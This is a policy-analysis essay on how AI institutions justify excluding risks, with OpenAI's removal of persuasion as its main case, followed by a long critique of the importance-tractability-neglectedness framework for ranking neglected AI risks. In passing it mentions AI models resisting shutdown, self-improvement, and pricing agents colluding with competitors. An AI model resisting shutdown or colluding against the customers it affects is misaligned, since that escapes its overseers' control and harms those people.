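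A gap analysis of the Preparedness Framework alone would find that OpenAI had dropped the risk. Including both documents would increase breadth but hardly change depth, because OpenAI listed the risk to meet a legal requirement that did little to change how it handles the risk.

### The UK AI Security Institute and bias

Government bodies also narrow their remits. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, including the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented the change as a renewed focus and said the institute's work would stay the same. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias.

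The decision makes sense as specialization. People who can test whether a model helps with a biological weapon are scarce, and a small institute may do more good by concentrating on that. But specialization works only if somebody else takes on the rest. Britain's equality and data protection regulators can act against biased decisions, but a defender of the institute's choice would have to show that these regulators have enough technical staff to find bias inside AI systems, or can get help from people who do.

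### What a well-reasoned exclusion includes

Four things make it possible to check an exclusion from outside:

- Published criteria, which let readers see whether the institution treats all risks alike.
- Evidence applied to those criteria, so that readers learn which test the risk fails and why.
- A named body or mechanism that handles the risk instead, unless the risk is too small to need one.
- A condition for reopening the decision.

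In its 2025 revision, OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities. It moved them to a list of "research categories", which staff keep studying in case the capabilities need tracking later. The table compares OpenAI's explanations of the two decisions.

| | Persuasion | Nuclear and radiological |
|---|---|---|
| **Criteria** | Five published tests | The same five tests |
| **Evidence** | A statement that persuasion does not meet the criteria | Much of the expertise is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can study the risk fully without access to secrets |
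| **Handled instead by** | Usage rules, misuse investigations, work on standards and state laws | Safeguards that make models refuse dangerous requests, and consultation with US national security officials |
| **Reopening** | General reviews of which risks to track | Periodic reviews of new research, which go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |

OpenAI explained its nuclear decision better than its decision on persuasion. A reader who doubts the nuclear decision can check whether fissile material is hard to obtain, or ask the officials whether OpenAI consults them. To check the persuasion decision, the reader would first have to guess which of the five tests the company had in mind.

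The substitutes for tracking persuasion are real measures, but most deal with politics. Google DeepMind's experiments also covered money and health, which a ban on political campaigning doesn't address. OpenAI studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being, but a study can't hold back a release the way a tracked risk can.

The weakest part of the persuasion decision is the provision for reopening it. OpenAI promises periodic reviews of its tracked and research categories, but persuasion belongs to neither. Google DeepMind's commitment to review its whole framework at least once a year is better, but an annual schedule doesn't specify what evidence should change the decision. A more useful condition would specify an observable event, such as an influence operation that measurably changed how people voted.

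### When a stated reason is a rationalization

An institution can produce all four and still have decided for other reasons. OpenAI published its five tests and removed persuasion in the same document, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests led to the decision or the company wrote them to fit it. Criteria deserve more trust when an institution publishes them before making the decisions they apply to.

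The timing gave critics another reason to be suspicious. OpenAI had rated its o1 model "medium" on persuasion in 2024, and the old rule would have barred OpenAI from selling a model rated one level higher. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them.

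Self-interest doesn't explain the whole revision, though. OpenAI kept tracking cyber capabilities, and evidence about them helped bring about the training pause in 2026. A company that only wanted to avoid delays would have had good reason to stop tracking cyber capabilities too.

A better check is to apply the same tests to a risk the institution kept. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because it could speed up AI progress in ways that are hard to follow, with harmful consequences that are hard to predict. Faster research doesn't kill anyone directly, so the severe harm would come through later steps. If an indirect path is enough for self-improvement, an indirect path from mass manipulation to a harm such as political violence deserves the same consideration. OpenAI might fairly answer that self-improvement differs because it makes every other risk worse, but it doesn't make that comparison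 in its explanation of the changes.

A company that stops working on a risk to save money can still be right that the risk is small. A bad motive is a reason to ask for evidence from people who don't share the company's interest.

### Omissions without an explanation

Most omissions come without a stated reason. Legislators, for example, seldom explain why they didn't write a bill. Companies also divide their work between documents. Google has other practices for risks outside its Frontier Safety Framework, so the framework's lack of a bias threshold doesn't show that the company ignores bias.

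Explaining why a risk was excluded can also attract criticism. Mowshowitz notes that other laboratories' similar frameworks also left out persuasion at the time. OpenAI drew the headlines because it had once listed the risk and then publicly explained why it was removing it. If critics treat explained exclusions more harshly than unexplained ones, institutions have a reason not to explain them.

Coverage scores can create a different distortion. On the scale that Hung and colleagues use, an institution that writes two sentences on why it will not deal with a risk could score higher than one that has never thought about the risk, although neither acts on it. Analysts would do better to record explained exclusions separately.

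When a gap has no explanation, an analyst can ask for one. For *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Axios asked Google DeepMind what it was doing to limit harmful manipulation. A representative said the company was tracking the capability and had developed new tests with human participants. Six months later, the company released its study materials, so other researchers can now run the tests.

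## The view that a gap counts only together with importance and tractability

People who call a gap neglect and people who call it triage often disagree about how much harm the risk would do and how much of that harm more effort would prevent, neither of which a coverage count measures. Some philanthropists and their advisers combine both with the amount of effort already going to a problem, using the ITN (importance, tractability and neglectedness) framework. On this view, a low count is relevant but means little until someone has estimated importance and tractability.

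Neglectedness here means only how little effort now goes to a problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, preferred the word "uncrowdedness" in his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, because people also call a problem neglected to mean that it should get more effort. Gap analyses can cause the same confusion, since a risk can get little effort without deserving more.

### Where the framework came from

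The framework grew out of GiveWell Labs, a project in which the charity evaluator GiveWell looked for good causes outside its usual field of well-tested aid programs. GiveWell's *Strategic cause selection* (2012) gave an early list of criteria. A good cause had a large gap between the world as it was and as it could be, few people able to close that gap by paying or voting for the change, and few other strong donors. GiveWell also favored causes where the existing strong donors were getting excellent results. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *ITN framework* dates the framework to around 2013, but in April 2014 GiveWell's *Current Research Priorities* still described the project as not fully committed to specific criteria.

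The three factors appeared in print a month later, when Holden Karnofsky explained in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014) how GiveWell was choosing political causes to fund. Importance was the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large policy victory, and tractability was the prospect of winning one. Crowdedness was how much of the existing advocacy pushed for similar goals. Karnofsky thought his team could judge each factor only at "low resolution". Rather than multiply the factors, he looked for causes that clearly stood out on one and did at least as well as similar causes on the others.

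In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (December 2014), Cotton-Barratt asked what it is worth spending on a research problem when nobody knows how hard it is. He assumed that an extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where z is everything spent so far and k is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the extra dollar is worth kB/z. Cotton-Barratt noticed that B, k and 1/z corresponded to scale, tractability and neglectedness, although he had not set out to reproduce those factors.

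Cotton-Barratt applied a version of the formula to nuclear fusion, using rough guesses. Suppose the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and researchers have a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times its current level. The return on an extra dollar is then (0.5 × 1,000) ÷ (5 × ln 100), or about $22. The formula uses the logarithm of the difficulty, so a large error in guessing the difficulty has a much smaller effect on the result. If researchers had to spend 10,000 times as much for the same chance, the return would fall only by half, to $11. He concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, except where a solution is impossible or certain to be far off.

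80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, turned the formula into a scoring system. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, it scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, so users can add scores instead of multiplying. The organization used to score solvability, its word for tractability, qualitatively, but later redefined it as the share of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources.

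Both organizations still use all three factors. GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that describes its current method in *Strategic Cause Selection*. It gives significantly more weight to importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less to tractability, which it found hard to assess over the medium term. It prefers neglected causes but does not require a cause to be neglected. 80,000 Hours has changed less. Its current career guide, *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, still multiplies the factors together, so a problem ten times as neglected is ten times as good to work on, all else equal.

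### The formula step by step

Let I be the importance of a risk, the harm that people would avoid if the whole risk disappeared. Let R be the effort spent on it so far, and p the share of the risk that this effort has removed. The good done so far is I × p, and a little more effort adds to it at the rate

marginal value = I × dp/dR

Here dp/dR is the share of the risk that one more unit of effort would remove. People seldom know it directly. Multiplying and dividing by R splits it into two parts that may be easier to judge:

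dp/dR = (R × dp/dR) × (1/R)

The part in the first bracket is tractability, T. It measures how much of the risk a *proportional* increase in effort would remove: if 1% more effort would remove 0.1% of the risk, T is 0.1. Cotton-Barratt describes it as an elasticity, although economists usually compare one percentage change with another, and T compares a percentage change in effort with a share of the whole problem. The remaining part, 1/R, is neglectedness. Together they give

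marginal value = I × T × 1/R

This is algebra and holds for any smooth relationship between effort and progress. It doesn't show that low effort is a good sign, because T also contains R. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022), Thomas Kwa gives the example of a pile of trash in a backyard. Each dollar paid to a hauler removes about the same amount of trash, however much the owner has already spent. T then grows in proportion to R, so the two cancel and neglectedness makes no difference.

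Low effort becomes a good sign if T stays roughly constant as effort grows. As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, this amounts to assuming that progress follows the logarithm of effort:

p = T × ln R + a constant, so dp/dR = T/R

Each doubling of effort then removes the same share of the risk, about 0.69 × T, whatever the starting level. Going from $1 million to $2 million reduces the risk as much as going from $50 million to $100 million, at one-fiftieth of the cost. So under logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/R.

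Cotton-Barratt argues for expecting this pattern in fields made up of many separate problems. Suppose a field contains ten tasks that take a day each, ten that take ten days each and ten that take 100 days each, all equally useful. People who start with the easiest tasks spend 10 days on the first group, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third, and they gain the same benefit from each group. The argument holds only if difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and hard tasks are not systematically more useful than easy ones.

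Cotton-Barratt cites some evidence of diminishing returns to research. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly, while research spending has grown exponentially. He also warns that this pattern can fail at the very start and very end of a field. Critics of the framework emphasize this exception because many AI risks that get little attention belong to fields that have barely started.

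### Two risks compared

Suppose a regulator can spend a little more money on reducing either of two risks. The numbers below are invented. Importance is measured in some unit of harm, and resources in millions of dollars a year.

| | Importance | Tractability | Resources | Value of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 100 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Risk B | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Risk B, if it is harder to reduce | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |

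Risk A is ten times as harmful as Risk B but gets fifty times the money. If the two are equally tractable, extra money does five times as much good on B. If B is only a tenth as tractable as A, the same money does half as much good on B as on A. B's resources are the same in both cases, and a gap analysis can measure only resources, so a gap alone isn't enough to rank the two risks.

The formula does help an analyst decide what to find out. B is the better choice if its tractability is above 0.02, one-fifth of A's, so the analyst only needs to know whether it is above that threshold, not its exact value.

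A tenfold difference in tractability is possible, but it is a strong claim. At a tractability of 0.01, it would take ten doublings of effort, or about a thousand times the present level, to reduce B as much as one doubling reduces A. Kwa thinks that most solvable problems are easier than that, and that the exceptions tend to be problems nobody has a plan for solving. Anyone who dismisses a risk that few people work on as intractable should be able to explain which obstacle makes it so unusual.

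The figures in the last column are rates for small additions. An extra unit would double the money spent on B and yield about 0.69 rather than 1.0, which doesn't change the order. Larger additions do, because once B's resources reach 5, the next unit is worth 0.2 for either risk. The regulator should then begin dividing new money between them. With equal tractability, the best division of a large budget would give A ten times as much as B.

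In his talk, Cotton-Barratt distinguishes marginal priority, which is about where the next unit of resources should go, from absolute priority, which is about how much a problem should get in total. In the second row of the table, B has the higher marginal priority and A has the higher absolute priority. A critic can want more work on multi-agent risks, for example, and still agree that system security should get most of the money.

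Real estimates would be far less certain than these numbers. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the total scores differ by four points or more, a hundredfold difference in value. B's fivefold advantage over A equals about 1.4 points, so 80,000 Hours would treat it as a close call.

### What counts as resources

R covers several kinds of effort. 80,000 Hours looks at annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters, and goes by whichever shows the most effort. By this rule, a problem with 1,000 staff and $10 billion a year is crowded because of the money. Karnofsky separated public attention, money from interest groups and money from philanthropists, since a policy field can have plenty of academic research but hardly any work by think tanks. Donny Feng, in an essay on neglectedness, adds that a well-funded field may still lack people with the right skills.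 One more specialist could then achieve a lot even though more money would achieve little.

The period over which spending is counted also matters. Bed nets against malaria wear out within a few years, so the value of another net depends on recent spending. Vaccine research accumulates, so the relevant figure is all spending since the research began. Regulation has features of both, because a statute stays in force after the year legislators pass it, but inspectors need salaries every year.

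Some effort reduces a problem without being aimed at it. Few laboratories work directly on the causes of aging, for example, but much of the progress probably comes from general biomedical research. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of R and accounts for it in solvability instead, because other people will already have tried many of the promising ideas. An analyst could treat a police unit that investigates all kinds of fraud, including fraud committed with AI, the same way. The analyst can leave the unit out of R as long as the tractability estimate reflects its work. If neither figure accounts for that work, extra effort will look more valuable than it is.

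A count of documents measures none of these things. If we used the federal counts in place of R, multi-agent risks, with nine documents, would be 37 times as neglected as system security, with 332. AI welfare, with no documents, would be infinitely neglected, and a dollar spent on it would be infinitely valuable. 80,000 Hours avoids such results by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem until a comprehensive search shows otherwise, because even obscure problems usually attract somebody.

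Documents also differ in their practical effect. A statute that funds inspectors and lets them fine companies can do more about a risk than a hundred bills that each give it one sentence, but the bills add a hundred times as much to the count. Scoring documents for depth corrects only part of this, because a bill that died in committee can earn the top score for its detailed procedures even though it never took effect.

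A lot of effort leaves few policy documents behind. Scientists who study collusion between AI agents publish papers, and a regulator that enforces an old law against a new kind of product brings cases. OpenAI's two-week training pause and extra monitoring took time and computing power but added nothing to any federal text. Outside AI, Coefficient Giving started a fund against lead poisoning in 2024 that gave out $42 million in its first year and more than tripled philanthropic spending on the problem. Counting lead laws would not have revealed that increase.

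Document counts can overstate or understate the effort spent on a risk. Legislators can mention a popular worry with almost no effort, so a long list of documents may reflect little work. A short list may also reflect a lot of work, so a low count doesn't set a reliable upper or lower limit on effort.

Document counts are more useful for measuring legislators' own effort. A congressional committee could use them to learn where its staff have spent their drafting time. For most other purposes, an analyst would do better to look up agency budgets, research grants and the number of specialists for a handful of risks. That takes longer than counting documents that somebody has already scored, but these are concrete quantities that can be added up.

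80,000 Hours warns that importance and resources must refer to the same problem, and that narrowly defined problems can look more pressing than broad ones. Suppose the MIT catalogue had split multi-agent risks into collusion and cascading failures. Each new category would have had at most nine documents, and probably fewer, so both could have ranked lower for coverage even though the amount of work was the same. In the formula, each would also have had less importance than the original category, which would offset the smaller R, but a ranking by document counts doesn't account for importance.

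### Neglectedness as a screening device

Importance and tractability can overturn a ranking based on neglectedness, but its defenders still want to study it because they think it is the easiest of the three to estimate. Cotton-Barratt considers it a tricky empirical question, whereas the scale of the benefits is speculative and the amount of work still needed is mostly guesswork. 80,000 Hours also finds solvability the hardest factor to score, because it depends on the future rather than on things people can already measure.

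Neglectedness also varies a great deal. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming, a difference of more than a thousandfold. In a closer comparison, Coefficient Giving notes that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets roughly 100 times as much research funding. Those figures took little work to find and are reason enough to look into tuberculosis research, though they don't prove it is the better investment.

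This makes neglectedness useful for shortening a long list. Coefficient Giving has looked into hundreds of causes since 2012, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms, too many to study closely. Its staff begin with a shallow investigation, reading background material and interviewing experts to learn what the problem is, what anyone could do about it and who is already working on it. Promising causes go on to a full literature review, a draft strategy and sometimes a few exploratory grants. The organization decides whether to start a fund and hire someone to run it only after these steps.

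A gap analysis could feed into the shallow stage, since nobody will estimate the tractability of every risk in the MIT catalogue. Finding nine documents on multi-agent risks would justify interviewing some specialists, but not yet passing a law.

However, screening AI risks on low coverage alone would discard good candidates, since Coefficient Giving still finds valuable opportunities in crowded fields that are important enough. Karnofsky's approach suggests keeping any risk that clearly stands out on one factor. A risk covered by hundreds of documents would stay on the list if experts thought it exceptionally harmful, or if a promising way to reduce it had just appeared.

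It also helps to ask why a problem gets so little effort. 80,000 Hours treats neglectedness as a good sign only where other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. For example, they may not value those who would benefit, such as future generations. An analyst can ask whether markets, governments or charities have any reason to deal with the risk on their own.

Early work on a neglected problem also helps show how tractable it is. If no one has tried to reduce a risk, it could easily be more solvable than people think, and a small study or grant may be the only way to find out. Even a discouraging result is useful, because it spares others the expense of a larger program.

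The framework's defenders would not use it where someone has already measured what an extra dollar achieves. 80,000 Hours recommends comparing such results directly if they share a common outcome measure, as health economists do with years of healthy life. A regulator who knows that a year of staff time would remove 2% of a risk already has dp/dR, and should not also give the risk extra credit for being neglected, because that would count the same fact twice. Such figures are rare for political advocacy and original research, and most proposals for dealing with AI risks that get little attention involve one or the other.

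## The view that neglectedness is a poor guide

Many critics of neglectedness come from effective altruism, the movement that popularized the ITN framework. They accept that a problem's importance and the good that more effort would do both matter, but they doubt that anyone can learn much about either from how much effort the problem already gets.

In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) attributes part of the problem to the ambiguity of the word "neglected". People who call a problem neglected may mean that extra resources would pay for promising projects, that they care about the problem much more than the rest of society does, or that few people or dollars go to it. A funder needs to know about the promising projects. Concern and spending are easier to measure, but Oesterheld argues that they matter only as proxies and are hard to translate into returns, because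 the returns to extra effort follow different curves in different fields. A gap analysis is even less direct, since it starts from documents, which are a poor proxy for spending.

### One observation counted three times

An analyst who finds that almost nobody works on a risk can easily count that fact three times. The risk scores well on neglectedness, and it also seems important because nobody has reduced the harm yet, and tractable because nobody has tried the most promising remedies. The three scores look like separate reasons to act, although they all result from low attention.

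The usual remedy is to judge each factor as if the others were fixed. To judge importance, the analyst asks how much harm the risk would do if nobody did anything about it. To judge tractability, the analyst asks how easy the risk would be to reduce compared with others that get equally little effort. The analyst has to ask both questions about every risk in the comparison. This will tend to raise the estimated importance of well-covered risks such as system security, where the remaining harm may look modest because so many people are working to prevent it.

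Multiplying average scores for importance, tractability and neglectedness can also give the wrong result when the factors are correlated. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (October 2025), a draft that defends the framework, concedes that the three are not independent. Suppose an analyst thinks a risk is equally likely to be serious but hard to reduce (importance 100, tractability 0.01) or minor but easy to reduce (importance 10, tractability 0.1). Importance times tractability is 1 in both cases, but multiplying the average importance (55) by the average tractability (0.055) gives about 3, which is three times too high. The draft says that critics somewhat exaggerate the problem and that the full correction is too unwieldy to use. An analyst can avoid most of the error by calculating each scenario separately and averaging at the end.

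*ITN 201* (August 2025) gives the same warning as 80,000 Hours about mismatched definitions. In a gap analysis, someone might measure a risk's importance by all the harm from AI-driven unemployment, but measure its neglectedness by counting only the documents that match one catalogue entry on the devaluation of human effort.

These are all scoring mistakes that careful analysts can avoid. A low count is still evidence, as long as analysts include it only once in the calculation.

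### Dividing by zero

80,000 Hours measures tractability against a percentage increase in resources. When nobody works on a problem, any effort is an infinite increase, so its formula has no meaningful answer. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on 80,000 Hours' version of the framework, considers this a fatal flaw. The same flaw makes a risk with no documents look infinitely neglected.

The essay objects more generally to measuring contributions in percentages. A $100 gift to a charity that has already received $100,000 increases its resources by 0.1%, while a $200 gift to one that has received $1 million increases them by only 0.02%. By this measure, the larger gift counts for a fifth as much because of what other people gave earlier.

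The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar, so they don't affect the final answer. *Against neglectedness* compares this to multiplying and dividing by the number of dragons in Westeros, the fictional continent in *Game of Thrones*. The percentages are unnecessary if people can already estimate the good done per dollar, and may not help if they can't.

One reader replied in the comments that the cancellation is deliberate. Everyone wants to know the good done per dollar, but it is hard to estimate in one step, and the separate parts are often easier to measure and compare. Where existing resources are zero, people can use absolute amounts instead of percentages. Economists accept a similar limitation in price elasticities, which also compare percentage changes and break down at zero.

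Splitting the estimate can introduce its own errors, as another reader showed with an imaginary village. Each villager has received $2,000, which gives 9 units of benefit out of a possible 15. A total of $3,000 would give 12 units, and $4,000 would give 14. Doubling the money from $2,000 to $4,000 therefore adds 5 units, a third of the maximum. An extra $1,000 is half a doubling, so the formula puts its benefit at 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2.5 units. It actually adds 3, because the first half of the doubling does more good than the second.

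Some critics would skip the factors whenever they can estimate marginal value directly, and a rough lower bound is sometimes enough. Suppose that collusion between pricing programs costs shoppers $500 million a year, and that a $2 million study has at least a 1% chance of bringing an effective ban one year sooner. The study is then worth at least $5 million. The analyst has to consider whether someone else would do the same study, but doesn't need to total all spending on AI agents.

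Critics worry at least as much that people dismiss crowded problems too quickly. *Against neglectedness* criticizes 80,000 Hours for listing the US government's direct spending on climate change, roughly $8 billion a year, as an argument against working on it. The essay argues that an entrepreneur would hardly treat a large injection of cash into a field as a reason to stay out. It also argues that large problems take longer to run out of good opportunities. For example, building a robust system of global governance involves vastly more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, so returns to work on governance should fall more slowly.

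The same caution applies to high coverage. Many federal documents address system security, but perhaps none of them requires the most useful safeguard. A legislator with a good proposal shouldn't drop it because of the number of existing documents.

### Problems that pay off late

Neglect counts in favor of working on a problem only if returns diminish, so that early work achieves more than later work. *Against neglectedness* describes a class of "clustered value problems" where returns don't diminish in this way, because the work yields little until the last piece is in place. A half-developed vaccine, for example, protects nobody. If finishing it takes a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally, whether early or late.

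Early work can even be worth less than later work. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), the animal-welfare writer saulius explains that he used to count it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on problems such as the treatment of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes, but came to see it as a disadvantage too. Newcomers have to gather basic knowledge, found an organization staffed by beginners and persuade people to care about something they have never heard of. By contrast, somebody who wants to support a suicide hotline can fund an existing one and hire people who know how to run it.

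In an interview that saulius quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill described the resulting pattern as an S-curve. At first nobody knows what to do, and returns rise as people find out where they can contribute. Later the good opportunities run out and returns fall. This favors concentrating on a few new problems, because someone who spreads a budget across many may never get past the set-up costs of any.

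Feng's rule of thumb is that returns tend to diminish when the work consists of separate units that don't affect one another, such as handing out bed nets, and may rise when each contribution makes the others more valuable. Feng's main example is solar power, which supplies about 7% of the world's electricity. Investment in renewable energy, most of it in solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025. Feng argues that further spending still lowers costs and helps build the storage and grid connections that make earlier spending more useful, even though the field is crowded by the usual reasoning.

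Returns are less certain to diminish in philanthropy than in markets. If a company's costs fall as it grows, it can expand and undercut its competitors until further growth stops helping. According to *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, charities and research fields often lack such a mechanism, because donors may not notice that a larger program would be more effective. Regulators plausibly lack one too, since their budgets don't grow automatically when their work becomes more productive.

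Defenders of neglectedness have a strong reply to the vaccine example. Cotton-Barratt developed his logarithmic formula for problems that yield no benefit until they are solved. If nobody knows how much work such a problem needs, even to within a factor of a thousand, an early million dollars is more likely to be decisive than a late one. The benefit still comes all at once, but the expected benefit of each extra dollar falls as spending grows.

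That reply works for research problems of unknown difficulty but fails where people know roughly what is missing. If an agency needs 20 inspectors before it can visit any company regularly, hiring the first one is unlikely to be decisive.

The October 2025 draft offers the more general defense that the formal ITN equation can accommodate any curve, including one that is flat until set-up costs are paid. This is true, but it means giving up the shortcut, because an analyst who has to know the curve before interpreting a low figure for resources can't use that figure to guess the curve.

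The historical evidence is open to interpretation too. In the discussion under *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a commenter cites research that found diminishing returns across science and technology. The post's author replies with figures from the same research on computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year. Returns have therefore fallen if measured in doublings but risen enormously if measured in transistors. Harm from AI can't fall below zero, so returns on reducing it must eventually diminish, but they needn't do so from the first dollar.

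### A duty without an enforcer

Law has many of the features that make early work unproductive. A bill that falls one vote short changes nothing, and a legal duty may achieve little until somebody checks whether companies comply. The following invented example gives the costs and effects of a new AI rule that a legislature is considering.

| Step | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Share removed per $1 million |
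|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators pass a duty to report dangerous failures | $2 million | 1% | 0.5% |
| An agency hires inspectors who can fine companies | $5 million | 20% | 4% |
| The agency hires a second team of inspectors | $5 million | 10% | 2% |

The bare duty does the least good per dollar, although someone who assumed diminishing returns would expect it to do the most, because nobody has done anything about the risk before. The inspectors do eight times as much good per dollar, but they would have nothing to enforce without the duty.

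Suppose an equally harmful risk already has both a duty and one team of inspectors, and the same figures apply to it. A legislature that can pay for a duty and inspectors together removes 21% of the uncovered risk for $7 million, or 3% per million, compared with 2% from a second team for the covered risk. A legislature that can pass only the duty should hire the second team instead.

Legislators often pass a duty first and hope that money for enforcement will follow. In the example, this is the better choice if the chance of getting the inspectors is above 30%. At 50%, it removes an expected 11% of the risk for an expected $4.5 million, or about 2.4% per million. Some duties work without inspectors, because injured people can sue or companies comply to protect their reputations. The usual assumption of diminishing returns fits better when a rule depends less on a missing institution.

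saulius suggests looking for gaps within established causes, where most of the set-up costs are already in the past. For AI policy, that would mean giving an existing inspectorate a new duty before creating a new agency. A risk that barely appears in federal documents could be cheap to address if it resembles one that an agency already inspects for, and expensive if it doesn't. The count is the same in both cases.

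Working on an issue that already has many supporters can also be effective in politics. *Neglectedness is overrated* (June 2025) argues that new supporters make a movement more visible and harder for politicians to ignore, so they may attract more people rather than duplicate existing work. Its main example is the abolition of slavery, which broad coalitions, such as the alliance of Quakers and evangelical Christians, achieved while slavery was still profitable. The post speculates that neglectedness helps in charitable giving but is a disadvantage in political action.

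The example shows that successful movements can be large, but not how much one more supporter adds to a large movement. Many large movements fail. A commenter also objects that time and money spent on a popular cause can't go to a neglected one, so advocates need more than the general observation that crowds are powerful. They need a specific reason to think that extra support would speed things up, such as a bill known to be a few votes short.

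Feng also describes a possible multiplier effect from early work. Money given to a neglected field may draw the attention of other donors, while another grant to a well-funded field probably won't. The first bill on an AI risk could similarly draw other legislators' attention to that risk, even if the bill dies in committee. Anyone who relies on this effect should be able to say which donors or legislators are likely to follow.

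### Low attention as evidence of low promise

A risk may be neglected because other people looked at it and found that work on it would achieve little. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* starts with an extreme case, in which all other donors share your values and always give where the next dollar does the most good. They would move money to any cause that offered better returns until the advantage disappeared, so every funded cause would offer the same return, however much money it received. The unfunded causes would be the worst, because donors had avoided them for good reason, so searching for neglected causes would lead to bad ones.

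Real donors are less consistent, so the post builds a model with room for ignorance. The good done by work on a cause is

(K + u) × ln r

where r is the money other people spend on the cause, K is the importance and tractability that you can see, and u is the part that you can't. The next dollar does good at the rate (K + u)/r. If other people's spending has nothing to do with u, then u averages out to zero, and a cause with half the money offers twice the return. If other people know something about u, a small r suggests that u is low, and the advantage of neglected causes shrinks.

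Suppose two risks seem equally promising to you, with K = 10 for each, but one gets $50 million a year and the other gets $1 million. The rate of return then appears to be 0.2 for the well-funded risk and 10 for the other. The funding gap would be entirely justified only if facts you don't know reduced the poorly funded risk's K from 10 to 0.2, as could happen if the only known remedy doesn't work. But if other funders know only a little more than you do, their inattention should lower your estimate of K without making you abandon it.

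The weight to give legislators' inattention to a risk depends on how they choose topics. In the discussion under *Against neglectedness*, its author observes that if people sensibly pick the best problems within a field, they should also pick the best fields, so a crowded field would be a promising one. A reader answers that people choose much less carefully between causes than within them. Legislatures seem to do the same. A committee may compare several possible consumer protection rules with some care, but nobody divides topics among committees according to how much harm legislation on each topic could prevent.

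Inattention is more informative when it comes from several groups with different incentives. Federal drafters rarely mention multi-agent risks, and most frameworks in the MIT repository leave them out too. Many of the people who wrote those frameworks are researchers who don't have to face voters or lobbyists, so the shared omission is some reason to suspect that multi-agent risks are less promising to work on than they look. It would be a stronger reason if the researchers had been asked to assess these risks and had rejected them, but some probably wrote before AI agents were in wide use.

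### Reasons for neglect unrelated to merit

80,000 Hours treats low attention as a good sign only where people have bad reasons for it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* goes further and recommends choosing causes that other people undervalue because their values differ from yours, rather than causes that merely have little funding. Funding reflects everything other people know about a cause, good and bad, but a difference in values explains low funding without implying that they found anything wrong. *Everything is neglected* similarly suggests asking whose welfare lies at the edge of a donor's concern.

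The table lists some candidate explanations, with examples from AI and a question that could undermine each explanation.

| Why people may neglect the risk | Possible example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The victims are far away | Harm in countries that use foreign AI systems but have no say over their design | Do those countries' own regulators already deal with it? |
| The victims live in the future | Choices about AI that later generations can't reverse | Would people alive today suffer too, and so have reason to act? |
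| The victims aren't human | AI systems that may be sentient | Does anyone know what would help them? |
| The probability is small or uncertain | A rare accident that kills many people | Is the harm still large after allowing for the low probability? |
| Remedies will probably fail | Basic research with a small chance of a breakthrough | Would success be valuable enough to justify the odds? |

The checks are necessary because there can be a reason to expect bias against a risk even when the case for working on it has a real weakness. A low probability does make a risk less important, so the risk is neglected only if it gets less attention than its probability warrants. Future people can't vote or lobby, but some dangers to them may also be impossible to reduce now.

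Different reasons for neglect call for different kinds of work. People ignore distant, future or non-human victims mostly because they don't care enough about them, and this can last for generations. Errors about small probabilities are less stable, because people have a selfish interest in correcting them once a danger becomes vivid. Public attention to climate change and AI grew as both threats came to seem more real. A short campaign or an early study may be enough to bring others to work on risks of this kind, but risks to beings that few people care about may need committed supporters for a long time.

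If people would profit from solving a problem and have known about it for some time, the lack of a solution suggests that the problem is hard. This applies to only some multi-agent risks. A company loses money when its own agents crash one another, so it has good reason to look for a fix, and if it hasn't found one, the problem may be difficult. But the same company may earn more when its pricing agent colludes with a competitor's, and the customers who pay the higher prices may never find out. This incentive, like those Franklin and Crenson describe, could explain inattention to collusion even if the problem were easy to solve. The low count for multi-agent risks is therefore better evidence that collusion is neglected than that cascading failures within one company are.

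Neglect can also sustain itself. A researcher can spend a career failing to make fusion power work and still be respected, because everyone recognizes the goal. Someone who fails at an obscure problem has little to show for it, so talented people may avoid such problems even when they are no harder than famous ones.

### Which objections defeat the inference

Double counting and division by zero are faults in a calculation. Someone who counts low attention only once and measures effort in absolute amounts avoids both, and can still infer from low attention that a risk deserves a closer look.

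Late payoffs are a stronger objection to using neglectedness as a guide. A gap in the rules doesn't mean the next rule should fill it, because a first rule may achieve almost nothing without an institution to enforce it. The whole program, with the rule, the inspectors and the tests they need, may still be a good investment. Proposals to fill a gap should therefore give the cost of the complete program or estimate the chance that the missing parts will follow.

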